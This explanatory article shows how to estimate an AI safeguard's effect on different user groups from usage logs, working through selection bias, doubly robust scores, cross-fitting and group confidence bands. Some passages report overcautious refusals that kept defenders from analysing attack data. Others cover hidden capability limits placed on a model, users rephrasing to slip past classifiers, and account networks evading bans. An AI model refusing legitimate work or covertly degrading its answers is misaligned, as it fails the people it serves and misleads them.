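# Estimating how AI safeguards affect different groups of users from usage logs: causal forests and double machine learning

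## What does it mean to estimate a safeguard's effect from usage logs?

Companies that run AI chatbots refuse some requests, pass others to a weaker model and watch certain accounts more closely. These measures are safeguards, and their benefits and drawbacks depend on how users react. A user whose request is refused may rephrase it, drop it or take it to a competitor. Estimating a safeguard's effect means working out how much of that behaviour the safeguard caused. The data usually come from the company's usage logs, which record what users asked, how the system responded and what the users did next.

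A safeguard's effect is hard to estimate from a log because safeguards fall mostly on risky requests, and people who send risky requests tend to behave differently from other users anyway. If refused users leave more often than answered ones, part of the difference comes from the refusal and part from the kind of user and request that attracts refusals. Causal inference is the branch of statistics concerned with separating these two parts. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) teaches it with studies of job training, smoking and school meals, and the same vocabulary applies to safeguards almost unchanged.

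### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

An analyst first chooses a unit, which for a chatbot is normally the conversation or the account. Units that met the safeguard are called "treated", a term from medicine that doesn't imply the safeguard does any good. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of refusals in public chatbot logs, uses the conversation as its unit. The treatment is a refusal in the chatbot's first reply, and the outcome is whether the user writes again. For a ban or a monitoring tier, the account is a better unit, and the outcome might be the number of harmful requests from that account over the following month.

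Every case has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen if the safeguard applied, and Y(0) is what would happen if it did not. The safeguard's effect on that case is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each conversation either included a refusal or did not, so only one of the two outcomes occurred. Comparing the same user before and after a refusal does not solve this, because a user who left after the refusal might have left anyway. Ding gives the example of a headache that clears up after an aspirin. The headache might have cleared up without the aspirin, so the same person at two moments counts as two different units.

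Analysts can't measure the effect on a single case, so they estimate means. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all cases in the population studied. The effect on the treated is the mean over only the cases that met the safeguard. A group effect is the mean within a group that the analyst picks in advance, such as new accounts or business customers. Lechner and Mareckova (2025), in *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning*, build group effects from individual-level effects. Despite its name, an individual-level effect is a mean among cases that share the same full set of recorded features, and two users with identical records may react in opposite ways. Averaging individual-level effects over a group's members gives the group effect, and averaging them over everybody gives the average effect.

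The propensity, written e(x), is the probability that the safeguard applies to a case with features x. A confounder is a feature that influences both whether the safeguard applies and the outcome. Confounders can reverse a comparison. In kidney stone data that Ding reproduces, one treatment succeeded more often than another on small stones (93% against 87%) and on large ones (73% against 69%). Yet it succeeded less often over all patients (78% against 83%) because doctors had used it mainly on large stones, which are harder to cure.

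### A worked example

Take a log of 1,000 conversations, 800 of them low-risk and 200 high-risk. A refusal filter fires on 5% of the low-risk conversations and 90% of the high-risk ones. The outcome is whether the user continues. Without the filter, 60% of low-risk users and 30% of high-risk users would continue, and the filter's true effects are −2 and −17 percentage points. Setting chance variation aside, the log would look like this:

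| | Low-risk | High-risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Filter fires | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Filter does not fire | 760 | 20 | 780 |
| Users who continue after the filter fires | 58% | 13% | 21.2% |
| Users who continue when it does not fire | 60% | 30% | 59.2% |
| Difference, in percentage points | −2 | −17 | −38.0 |

The 38-point difference in the last column overstates how much the filter reduces continuation. The filter lowers continuation by 2 points in one kind of conversation and 17 in the other, so its average effect across both must be between 2 and 17 points.

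Comparing the two overall percentages is misleading because the treated and untreated groups differ in risk. High-risk conversations make up 82% of the 220 treated conversations but fewer than 3% of the 780 untreated ones, and high-risk users continue less often whatever the chatbot does. Kireyev describes the same pattern in real logs, where refusals concentrate on risky prompts whose users were already less likely to continue.

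Without the filter, 24 of the 40 treated low-risk users and 54 of the 180 treated high-risk users would have continued, or 35.5% of the 220 treated users. Among untreated users, 59.2% continued. So nearly 24 points of the raw gap would exist even without the filter. Ding calls this part selection bias and shows that the raw gap always equals the effect on the treated plus the selection bias. Subtracting the selection bias from the raw gap gives an effect on the treated of about −14.3 points.

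The analyst cannot do that subtraction directly, since no log contains what treated users would have done without the filter. Comparing like with like gets to the same place. Within the low-risk conversations, treated users continue at 58% and untreated users at 60%, which gives −2. Within the high-risk conversations it is 13% against 30%, which gives −17. Both numbers come straight from the log. What remains is to weight them for the question at hand:

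- For the average effect, the weights are the shares of all conversations: 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−17) = −5.0 points.
- For the effect on the treated, they are the shares of the 220 treated conversations: (40 × (−2) + 180 × (−17)) / 220 = −14.3 points.

The two answers are equally correct. The average effect compares a filter that fires on every conversation with one that never fires, and few operators would consider firing on every conversation. The effect on the treated describes what the present filter does to the conversations it stops. Of those 220, about 31 ended because of the filter, whereas the raw gap would have put the number at 84. An operator deciding whether to switch the filter off needs the effect on the treated, −14.3. The two answers differ because the filter fires more often at the risk level where it does more harm, and they would match if the effect were the same at both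 levels.

### What has to hold

The like-for-like comparison worked because the example was designed for it. With real logs, the comparison relies on assumptions, some of which can't be tested no matter how much data we have.

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded features, treatment is unrelated to what would have happened with or without it. In the example, this means the 180 high-risk conversations the filter stopped and the 20 it missed differ only by chance. Suppose, though, that the filter also uses the number of times an account has broken the rules, which the analyst's log omits. The stopped conversations would then come disproportionately from repeat offenders. If repeat offenders tend to keep trying whatever the chatbot does, the comparison understates how much the filter discourages users. Ding calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable",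 because testing it would require the missing potential outcomes. An analyst can only argue for it from knowledge of how the safeguard works.

Overlap is the condition that cases with any given features are sometimes treated and sometimes not, so that e(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. The example, with propensities of 0.05 and 0.90, barely satisfies it. The estimate for high-risk conversations depends on only 20 untreated cases, of which six continue, so one user deciding differently would move it by five points. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) notes that estimates become unreliable when treatment is nearly certain for some cases, because no comparable untreated cases remain. Some safeguards start out this way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched one of its Claude models with almost all biology queries blocked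 and rerouted to a less capable model. A log from that period would contain hardly any biology queries answered by the stronger model, so an analyst could learn very little from it about what the rerouting changed. Estimating the effect on the treated requires slightly less overlap than estimating the average effect, because it needs untreated counterparts for the treated cases but not treated counterparts for the untreated ones.

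Analysts also assume no interference, meaning that treating one case does not alter the outcome of another. Account bans badly violate this assumption. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that harvested its models' answers to train rival systems. Whenever Anthropic banned one account, another took its place, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. An analyst who compared banned accounts with the rest would credit the ban with the whole drop in the banned accounts' traffic, even though much of that traffic had moved to accounts in the comparison group. Treating the whole network as one unit would help, provided the company could recognise it.

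Two smaller conditions also apply. The treatment must be one well-defined thing, which refusals are not quite, since some are curt and others run to paragraphs. Kireyev groups them together anyway and interprets the result as the effect of the mix of refusals the model produces. Lechner and Mareckova point out that the features used for matching must also be ones the safeguard could not have changed. For instance, comparing refused and answered conversations of equal total length would hide the effect of refusals, because they do harm by cutting conversations short.

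### Why operators want group effects

An effect of −14.3 points on continuation is good if the people who leave were trying to build a weapon, but if they were nurses asking about a drug dose, the filter is failing them and losing the company customers. An operator can't use a single mean over both groups to decide whether to tighten or loosen the filter.

In July 2026, Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that an autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face. Leading American models refused to help the company analyse the attack data because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model. The report described fears that such guardrails would drive customers to Chinese rivals. Switching is also becoming easier, since Chinese open models are closing in on the American frontier at finding and exploiting security flaws, according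 to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A filter that drives defenders away while attackers simply try again would do more harm than good, but its average effect across both groups could still look acceptable.

The same problem arises in biology. When Anthropic launched its model with the broad block, it expected to frustrate legitimate users and accepted this to keep dangerous help from malicious ones. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends on both the block's effect on legitimate users and its effect on malicious users.

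Group effects can differ because the groups send different requests or because they react differently to refusals of similar requests. Suppose that in the worked example the effect depends only on risk level. A group of accounts with 5% high-risk conversations would then have a group effect of −2.75 points, and a group with 50% would have −9.5, even though neither group is unusually sensitive to refusals. But security professionals and criminals may react quite differently to a refusal even when their requests have identical risk scores, and then the group effects differ within a risk level. An operator thinking of exempting verified professionals cares mostly about this second kind of difference, and can find it only if the log records which users are professionals.

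### Why not run an experiment?

A randomised trial would remove most of these difficulties. If a coin flip decided where the filter fired, the treated and untreated groups would contain the same mix of low-risk and high-risk conversations. In the example, 49% of treated users and 54% of untreated users would continue, so the raw gap would equal the average effect of −5.0 points. Randomising also balances features that nobody recorded. Ding simulates 500 patients and a treatment that leaves them about half a point worse off on average. The raw gap is +2.17 when a doctor who knows how each patient would respond treats only those who would benefit, but −0.55, close to the true average effect, when the doctor flips a coin.

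Companies often run experiments on their products, but Kireyev argues that a trial of refusal policy requires the operator to deliberately answer risky prompts that it would otherwise refuse. In the example, deciding refusals by a fair coin would let through 100 high-risk conversations instead of 20 and refuse 400 harmless ones instead of 40. A company is unlikely to accept that for a better estimate when a single wrong answer might help someone make a pathogen. It also cannot run a trial on a model it has already retired, and the many businesses that build on another company's model cannot randomise refusals they do not control. Logs are the remaining option when a trial is not possible. Kireyev still prefers a trial for population-wide effects wherever one is possible, which seems right.

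Sorting conversations into risk levels works in the example because there is one confounder with two values, but it soon stops working with real logs. Kireyev describes each opening prompt with 1,025 numbers, and sorting conversations by all of them would leave most groups with only treated cases, only untreated cases or a single conversation. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that, under unconfoundedness, it is enough to compare cases with equal propensity, however many features it depends on. In a real log, the analyst seldom knows the propensity and has to estimate it from those same features, which is a prediction problem well suited to machine learning.

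Double machine learning trains models to predict who encounters the safeguard and what the outcome will be. It combines these predictions with the observed outcome to give each case a corrected score, then averages the scores over everyone or over a group to estimate the safeguard's effect. A causal forest grows many decision trees that separate cases by how strongly the safeguard appears to affect them. To estimate the effect for one kind of case, it compares cases with and without the safeguard, using those the trees most often group with that kind.

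## How do AI companies decide which requests and users meet a safeguard?

Both methods begin by predicting who meets the safeguard, so an analyst needs to know how the company decides. Anthropic and OpenAI explain much of this to their customers, though neither publishes its exact rules. The decision depends on the text of the request, the account's history, any special access the user has applied for, and the user's settings. Each of these introduces different confounders, and logs capture some of them much better than others.

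### The text of the request

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, but only vetted users get Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Both have since reached version 5.2.

Fable's safeguards come in layers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists training that makes the model decline dangerous requests, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, and later analysis of patterns of misuse. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that look for risky requests and risky answers. When one fires, the usual result is a fallback, in which a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus line answers instead. Opus models have classifiers of their own. The destination depends on the topic and on the model the user picked, according to Anthropic's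 *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*:

| Model the user picked | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology with both helpful and harmful uses | Building frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

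Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same destinations for cybersecurity and biology requests to the newest version.

The confounder here is the user's task, which reflects their job, skills and deadlines. A company's own logs should contain the text of each request, so in principle an analyst can use it to adjust for the task. But the classifiers check everything in the model's context, including files, web search results and stored memory. Suppose a classifier flags one of two identical prompts because of an attached file. An analyst who has only the typed messages may treat the difference as chance, even though people who attach files may also be more committed to finishing the task.

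Even a complete record of the text does not guarantee overlap. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average when it launched in June 2026. But on one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, according to a chart in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A log of tasks like those would contain no untreated cases.

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin frustrates users but helps the analyst, because harmless requests just inside it closely resemble harmless requests just outside it. If the classifiers stopped only blatant attempts to build malware, the log would contain almost no comparable requests that were let through.

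The rules also change over time. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which provides a natural experiment. With Fable 5.1, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, then had around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. An analyst who pools these months needs to include the classifier version as a feature, because the mix of users probably changed over the same period. The July classifier would have brought more ordinary programmers into the treated group, and that alone could shift the effect on the treated, even if users reacted to fallbacks the same way as before.

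### The history of the account

A request's text often leaves the user's purpose unclear. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer fixing software or an attacker looking for a way in. Companies therefore have a reason to look at the account too. Anthropic is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by considering "account trust signals". It does not name these signals, but past violations and account age are obvious candidates.

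If the signals reflect past conduct, past conduct becomes a confounder, as with the repeat offenders in the earlier example. The company must hold the signals somewhere to use them, but it might not keep them in the same log as the conversations. Outside researchers who work from public chat logs cannot see them.

The analyst needs each account's signals as they stood just before the request, because a trust score exported months later partly reflects what the user did after the fallback. A flag may also lower the account's trust score, which would make another fallback more likely and lead the safeguard to treat accounts that started out similar increasingly differently.

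Other account rules are simple and fully recorded. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it restricted one feature of its API, the interface developers use to build on its models, for accounts created from launch day onwards. Existing accounts kept the feature for the time being. Creation date alone determined which accounts were restricted, so there is no hidden confounder in the assignment. But there is also no overlap, because the restriction applied to every new account and no existing ones. A plain comparison therefore mixes the effect of the restriction with all the other differences between new and established customers.

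### Applications for special access

The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Professionals can apply for looser ones. Since October 2026 the program has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals and organisations can both apply.
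- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. Each can have up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

All three tiers adjust only the cybersecurity safeguards, and some permitted work is still blocked after approval. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* names these two programs as the way to get the newest Mythos model.

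OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By May, verified users were getting fewer classifier-based refusals for tasks such as malware analysis and checking that a patch works, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Safeguards still blocked malicious activity such as stealing credentials. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the added screening of cybersecurity requests, and Red also gives access to models trained for security work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their governance, biosafety and security controls before granting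 access.

Users on this route are selected twice, first when they choose to apply and then when the company decides whether to approve them. Anthropic invites people to apply if the safeguards are blocking their work, so applicants are mostly people who meet safeguards often and care enough to apply. Another October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the factors that affect approval, including the nature of the work, whether Anthropic can confirm who the applicant is, the legal environment and who the work is ultimately for. A large security firm with certificates and a public track record will get approval more easily than a small firm doing the same work. Large firms like this would probably use the model heavily under any safeguards, so a plain comparison of approved and unapproved accounts makes looser safeguards seem to increase usage more than they do.

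The company knows each account's tier, but the reasons for it are in the application files. Unless the analyst can join those files to the usage logs, much of the confounding remains. A better comparison group would be firms that applied at the same time and gained approval a little later, since they also wanted access and passed the review. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand is currently lengthening the wait for Red Team Access.

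The analyst should also check whom an approval covers. On Anthropic's Team plans it applies to every user, including those who do no security work, while on Enterprise plans an administrator assigns it by role. If Anthropic approves a Team plan with fifty users, it has made one decision, so an analyst who counts them as fifty independent treated cases will greatly overstate the certainty of the estimates.

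### The user's own settings

Users of Anthropic's apps can switch off automatic fallback to a weaker model. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model manually. The setting affects what happens after the classifier flags a request, but not whether it flags one. Comparing flagged conversations with the setting on and off therefore measures how a fallback differs from a pause, not the effect of flagging itself.

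Even that comparison has a confounder. Fallback is on by default, so people who turn it off have probably encountered it before and disliked it. A log can record the setting at the time of each request, but not the dislike that led the user to change it. On the API, fallback is off by default, so a flagged request stops unless the developer has configured a fallback. The person typing may be that developer's customer and have had no say in the setting.

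The user's choice of model also affects whether a request meets a safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. People with harder problems presumably choose the stronger model. Logs record which model they chose, but the difficulty of a problem is much harder to infer from a log.

Fable and Mythos require 30 days of data retention by default, but certain eligible customers are exempt and can use the models with no retention, so their usage is missing from the logs. If those customers are mainly large businesses with strict privacy rules, the remaining logs will be of little use for estimating how safeguards affect them.

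### Later turns are not fresh cases

After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger another fallback if it is still in the context.

Suppose a classifier flags the third turn of a 20-turn conversation and switches the user to a weaker model, and the user never switches back. Because of that one decision, the weaker model answers 18 turns. An analyst who counts each turn as a separate case and marks only the third as treated will put 17 of the weaker model's turns in the comparison group. Marking all 18 as treated is more accurate, but counting them as independent exaggerates the amount of data. In the worst case, where the outcomes of all 18 turns are perfectly correlated, the confidence interval is about four times too narrow (the square root of 18 is 4.2).

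Using the whole conversation as the unit avoids this but can introduce a different error. If each turn has a 1% chance of triggering the classifier, a two-turn conversation has a 2% chance of at least one flag and a 50-turn conversation has about a 40% chance. Flagged conversations would therefore be longer on average even if the safeguard had no effect. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing conversations at the same turn. For example, they can compare conversations first flagged on turn three with unflagged conversations that also reached turn three, using only features recorded up to then. Kireyev's choice of a refusal in the first reply also fixes the point of comparison.

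### "Refusal" covers several different responses

OpenAI gives an example of how much responses can vary when a user asks for a demonstration of a published software flaw. The default model might flag the chat and stop, or it might decline to write the exploit and offer safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the demonstration. Anthropic's users may get a pause, an answer from a weaker model, an answer that breaks off halfway, or a block. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the private reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5, for example. It charges for biology requests blocked before any output appears, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

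Pooling these responses can make the effect of a safeguard appear to differ between groups even when users react the same way to each response. Suppose a pause lowers continuation by 20 percentage points and a fallback lowers it by 2, for every kind of user. If developers get pauses 80% of the time and fallbacks 20% of the time, the pooled effect for developers is −16.4 points. If app users get the reverse mix, their pooled effect is −5.6 points. The gap arises only because developers get the harsher response more often, but an operator could mistake it for greater sensitivity to safeguards. The analyst should estimate the effect of each response separately, or at least report the mix within each group.

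Even if a request passes the classifiers, the model can still refuse it. Infosecurity Magazine reported OpenAI's results on a set of sensitive security requests. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for general users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. Removing the screening made little difference because the model itself still refused. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95%. For requests like these, it would be wrong to record Blue users as untreated, and comparing Blue with Red would mix the effect of looser safeguards with that of a different model.

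Some versions of a safeguard may be invisible to the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic reversed hidden limits on the model after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Users receive no notice of such limits, so they can react only to the worse answers the limits produce. An outside researcher's log would show those conversations as untreated.

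### When users retry or go elsewhere

In its help pages, Anthropic invites users to edit a blocked message and try again, so one case's treatment affects another's outcome. Suppose a classifier flags 100 conversations and all 100 users abandon them, but 60 start a new conversation with a narrower request that the classifier allows. An analyst who counts conversations would conclude that the safeguard lost 100 users, when it lost only 40. The 60 new conversations also join the untreated group, where these determined users probably raise the continuation rate and further widen the gap between flagged and unflagged conversations. Within a company, a blocked employee might instead pass the task to a colleague who has special access, which would raise the colleague's usage.

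Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding*, build this kind of interference into a model. Each unit i has a yes-or-no outcome x at each time t, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The probability of a yes, given the other units' outcomes, rises with the sum

α_i(t) + β z_i(t) + ξ Σ_j γ_ij x_j(t) + η x_i(t−1).

The first term stands for hidden confounders and the second for the treatment. The third adds up the influence of other units' outcomes, and the last carries over the unit's own previous outcome. If ξ is zero, units do not influence one another within a time step.

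However, this model would suit usage logs poorly. The analyst must know in advance who influences whom, which the γ terms describe. The model also assumes that treatments don't respond to earlier outcomes, but a safeguard that uses account history may do so. And β is the same for everyone, so the model cannot show whether some groups react more strongly than others.

A simpler remedy is to use a larger unit, following each user or organisation for, say, a month. This captures retries and help from colleagues but leaves fewer cases to analyse. It still misses work that people take to another company's model, because the operator has no logs of it.

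## How does double machine learning estimate an effect for each group?

Double machine learning starts from a table with one row per conversation or account. Each row holds the features recorded before the safeguard could act, a marker D that is 1 if the safeguard applied and 0 otherwise, and the outcome Y. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general method. It is called "double" because it predicts both the treatment, D, and the outcome, Y.

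Double machine learning predicts the treatment as well as the outcome because an estimate based on the outcome prediction alone can be biased. Machine learning models smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, and the resulting errors do not average out to zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated data with a known effect and predicted the outcome with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. An estimate that relied on this prediction alone was badly biased. Adding a prediction of the treatment made the estimate approximately unbiased on the same data.

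### Predicting each case from the others

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the log at random into several parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train the nuisance models on the rest. One model predicts treatment, one predicts the outcome with the safeguard and one predicts the outcome without it.
3. Use these models to make predictions for every case in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat until each fold has had its turn.
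5. Combine each case's predictions with its actual outcome to get its doubly robust score.
6. Average the scores within each group, and use their spread to calculate a standard error.

Steps 1 to 4 are called cross-fitting. Without it, a flexible model could partly memorise whether a particular user continued. Its prediction for that user would then be too close to what the user actually did, and the score would correct the prediction too little. Chernozhukov and colleagues demonstrate this bias with an artificial outcome model that is extremely accurate but contains a trace of each case's own random noise. The estimate was clearly biased, and cross-fitting removed the bias.

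They found that four or five folds worked better than two, because each model then trains on more of the data. In a usage log, all of an account's conversations should go into the same fold. Otherwise a model could memorise a user's habits from one conversation and use them to predict another, which cross-fitting is meant to prevent.

The estimate also depends somewhat on how the data are randomly split, so Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure with new splits and reporting the median. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (Fuhr, Berens and Papies, 2024) reviewed 36 applied papers and found that only eight had used more than one split.

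### The doubly robust score

For a case with features x, the models predict the propensity e(x) and the user's chance of continuing, which is μ1(x) if the filter fires and μ0(x) if it does not. The doubly robust score is

μ1(x) − μ0(x) + D (Y − μ1(x)) / e(x) − (1 − D) (Y − μ0(x)) / (1 − e(x)).

The difference μ1(x) − μ0(x) is the effect predicted by the outcome models. The next term corrects this estimate using treated cases. It takes the error in the predicted outcome, Y − μ1(x), and scales it up by dividing by e(x), because each treated case also has to represent similar cases that were not treated. If the filter fires on one in 20 low-risk conversations, each conversation it fires on represents 20. The last term does the same for untreated cases. Only one correction applies to each case, since D is either 1 or 0.

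In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the filter fires on 5% of low-risk conversations and 90% of high-risk ones. If Y is 1 when the user continues and 0 otherwise, and all three predictions are exactly right, the scores are:

| | User continues | User leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, filter fires | 8.38 | −11.62 |
| Low-risk, filter does not fire | −0.44 | 0.61 |
| High-risk, filter fires | 0.80 | −0.31 |
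| High-risk, filter does not fire | −7.17 | 2.83 |

Half of these scores can't be effects on one user, because a filter can't change a probability by more than 1. The scores make sense only when averaged. Of the 20 high-risk conversations that the filter missed, six have a score of −7.17 and 14 have a score of 2.83. Their mean is −0.17, the true effect for high-risk conversations. The mean over all 1,000 conversations is −0.05, or −5.0 percentage points. Scores are largest for the conversations whose actual treatment was least likely, and they grow without limit as propensities approach 0 or 1.

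The effect on the treated has its own score. With p for the share of all cases that are treated, it is

D (Y − μ0(x)) / p − (1 − D) e(x) (Y − μ0(x)) / (p (1 − e(x))).

This needs no model of what happens with the safeguard, since the treated cases show that directly. In the example it averages −14.3 points.

### Why small errors multiply

The score's main advantage is that it is robust to errors in the nuisance models. Suppose the outcome model predicts that 36% of high-risk users would continue without the filter, when 30% actually would, and the propensity model puts the filter's chance of firing on them at 88% instead of 90%.

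The outcome model alone gives an estimate of 36%, which is 6 points too high. Using only the propensity model means dividing the 3% of high-risk conversations that escaped the filter and continued by the predicted 12% chance of escaping. This gives 25%, which is 5 points too low. The score starts from the outcome model's 36%. Users who escaped the filter continued 6 points less often than that model predicted. The score multiplies this gap by 10%/12%, the actual escape rate divided by the predicted rate, and subtracts the resulting 5 points. Its estimate is 31%, which is 1 point too high.

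The same algebra works in general. If μ̂0 and ê are the predictions and μ0 and e the true values, the score's estimate of the continuation rate without the filter averages

μ̂0 + (1 − e)(μ0 − μ̂0) / (1 − ê) = μ0 + (μ̂0 − μ0)(e − ê) / (1 − ê).

The bias is the outcome model's error times the propensity model's error, divided by 1 − ê. It is zero if either model is right, so the score is called doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, halving both errors cuts the bias to about a quarter. This insensitivity to small errors is called Neyman orthogonality, which means that the derivative of the average score with respect to the nuisance models is zero at their true values.

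A confidence interval is trustworthy only if the bias is small compared with the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of cases N grows. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore require the product of the two models' root mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/√N. This holds if each error shrinks faster than N^(−1/4), which several machine learning methods can achieve under suitable conditions. With 10,000 conversations, N^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√N is 0.01, so the models can be much less precise than the effect estimate.

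Accuracy in one model can also make up for error in the other. If a company let through a random, known share of flagged requests, it would know the propensity, so the rate condition would hold however slowly its outcome model improved. In an ordinary log, an analyst can't verify the condition, because the true propensities and outcome chances are unknown. Even if it holds, a confounder missing from the log can bias the estimate.

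### Tuning the nuisance models

Tuning a machine learning model means choosing its settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree. A Microsoft data set shows how much these choices matter. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random sample of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) measured the true effect in the random sample, then tried to recover it using data from the users who had chosen whether to turn the feature on.

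Tuned boosted trees, which add many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, worked for a general measure of computer performance. The doubly robust estimate was generally closer to the truth when the nuisance models predicted new cases better. With the worst models, mostly flexible ones left at their default settings, the estimate was no better than the raw difference between users with and without the feature. Even the best models explained only about 13% of the variation in the outcome. Low accuracy alone is therefore not a warning sign, because much of what users do may be unpredictable from any record.

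Even after tuning, the best methods overestimated the effect on the outcome that the feature was designed to change. They estimated a 54% reduction when the true reduction was 43%, probably because the data lacked an important confounder.

*Double Machine Learning with High-dimensional Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) also warns that relying on default settings can bias the estimated effect. *Measurement Error and Nonlinear Confounding* (2026) tuned boosted trees and found that most of the chosen settings lay at the edge of the range it had searched, which usually means that better settings lie outside it. It then searched a wider range in three of its simulated conditions, but the error from having to learn the nuisance models did not fall in any of them, and in one it rose from 0.005 to 0.012. These results suggest that an analyst should always tune, but should not expect much from a very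 long search.

The choice of model deserves at least as much care. Fuhr and colleagues found that 27 of the 36 applied papers had used only one kind of model, most commonly lasso or random forests. Lasso is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets many of them to zero. In their simulations, it gave biased estimates when confounders had nonlinear effects, unless the analyst had added suitable transformations by hand. Safeguards are likely to cause this problem, because a classifier that fires above a risk threshold creates a sharp jump that a straight line fits badly. Fuhr and colleagues recommend boosted trees as the default.

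Settings are usually chosen to minimise prediction error, but that rule is open to question. *Double Machine Learning for Time Series* (2026) instead looks for a range of settings over which the error is stable and picks the best one within it. A model that is too simple leaves some confounding in place, while one that is too complex can absorb the variation in treatment that the estimate depends on. This approach seems sensible for usage logs too, but it was designed for data that follow one system over time.

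Tuning can also undermine cross-fitting if the settings are chosen using the cases to be predicted. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) recommends tuning separately within each set of training folds. It also cites evidence that tuning once on the whole log may do about as well with far less computation. Young and Dillon averaged 50 tuned versions of each model. Individual versions gave noticeably different estimates, but the differences were smaller than the standard error, so averaging matters less than choosing and tuning the model well.

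### From scores to group effects

The scores take a lot of computation, but the analyst can then estimate a group's effect by averaging its members' scores. The same scores can give effects for new accounts, business customers and any other group chosen in advance. The nuisance models should include the group label as a feature, since it may be a confounder.

Knaus (2020), in *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness*, applied this to 62,530 unemployed people in Switzerland. The outcome was how many of the next 31 months each person worked. He regressed the scores on a marker for being a foreigner, which gives the mean score for Swiss citizens and the difference between the two groups. Taking a language course added 3.62 months of work for Swiss citizens but only 0.71 for foreigners, with a standard error of 0.62. An overall average would not have shown that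 the courses did little for foreigners, who made up two-thirds of the participants.

The standard error of a group effect is the standard deviation of the group's scores divided by the square root of the number of cases in the group. Knaus explains that it needs no adjustment for having estimated the nuisance models if the rate condition holds. But if the data include several conversations per account, the analyst should cluster standard errors by account.

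These standard errors are often large. In the 1,000-conversation example, even with perfect nuisance models, the standard error would be 6.7 points for the average effect and 10.5 points for the high-risk group. The 95% confidence interval around the average effect of −5.0 would run from about −18 to +8. An operator would need a log about 100 times larger to reduce these standard errors to 0.7 and 1.1 points.

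### Joint bands for many groups

Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing its group's true effect. If an operator examines 20 independent groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses, so an apparent effect in one group may be due to chance. A joint confidence band widens the intervals so that together they have a 95% chance of containing every group's true effect. For 20 independent groups, each interval has to extend about 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

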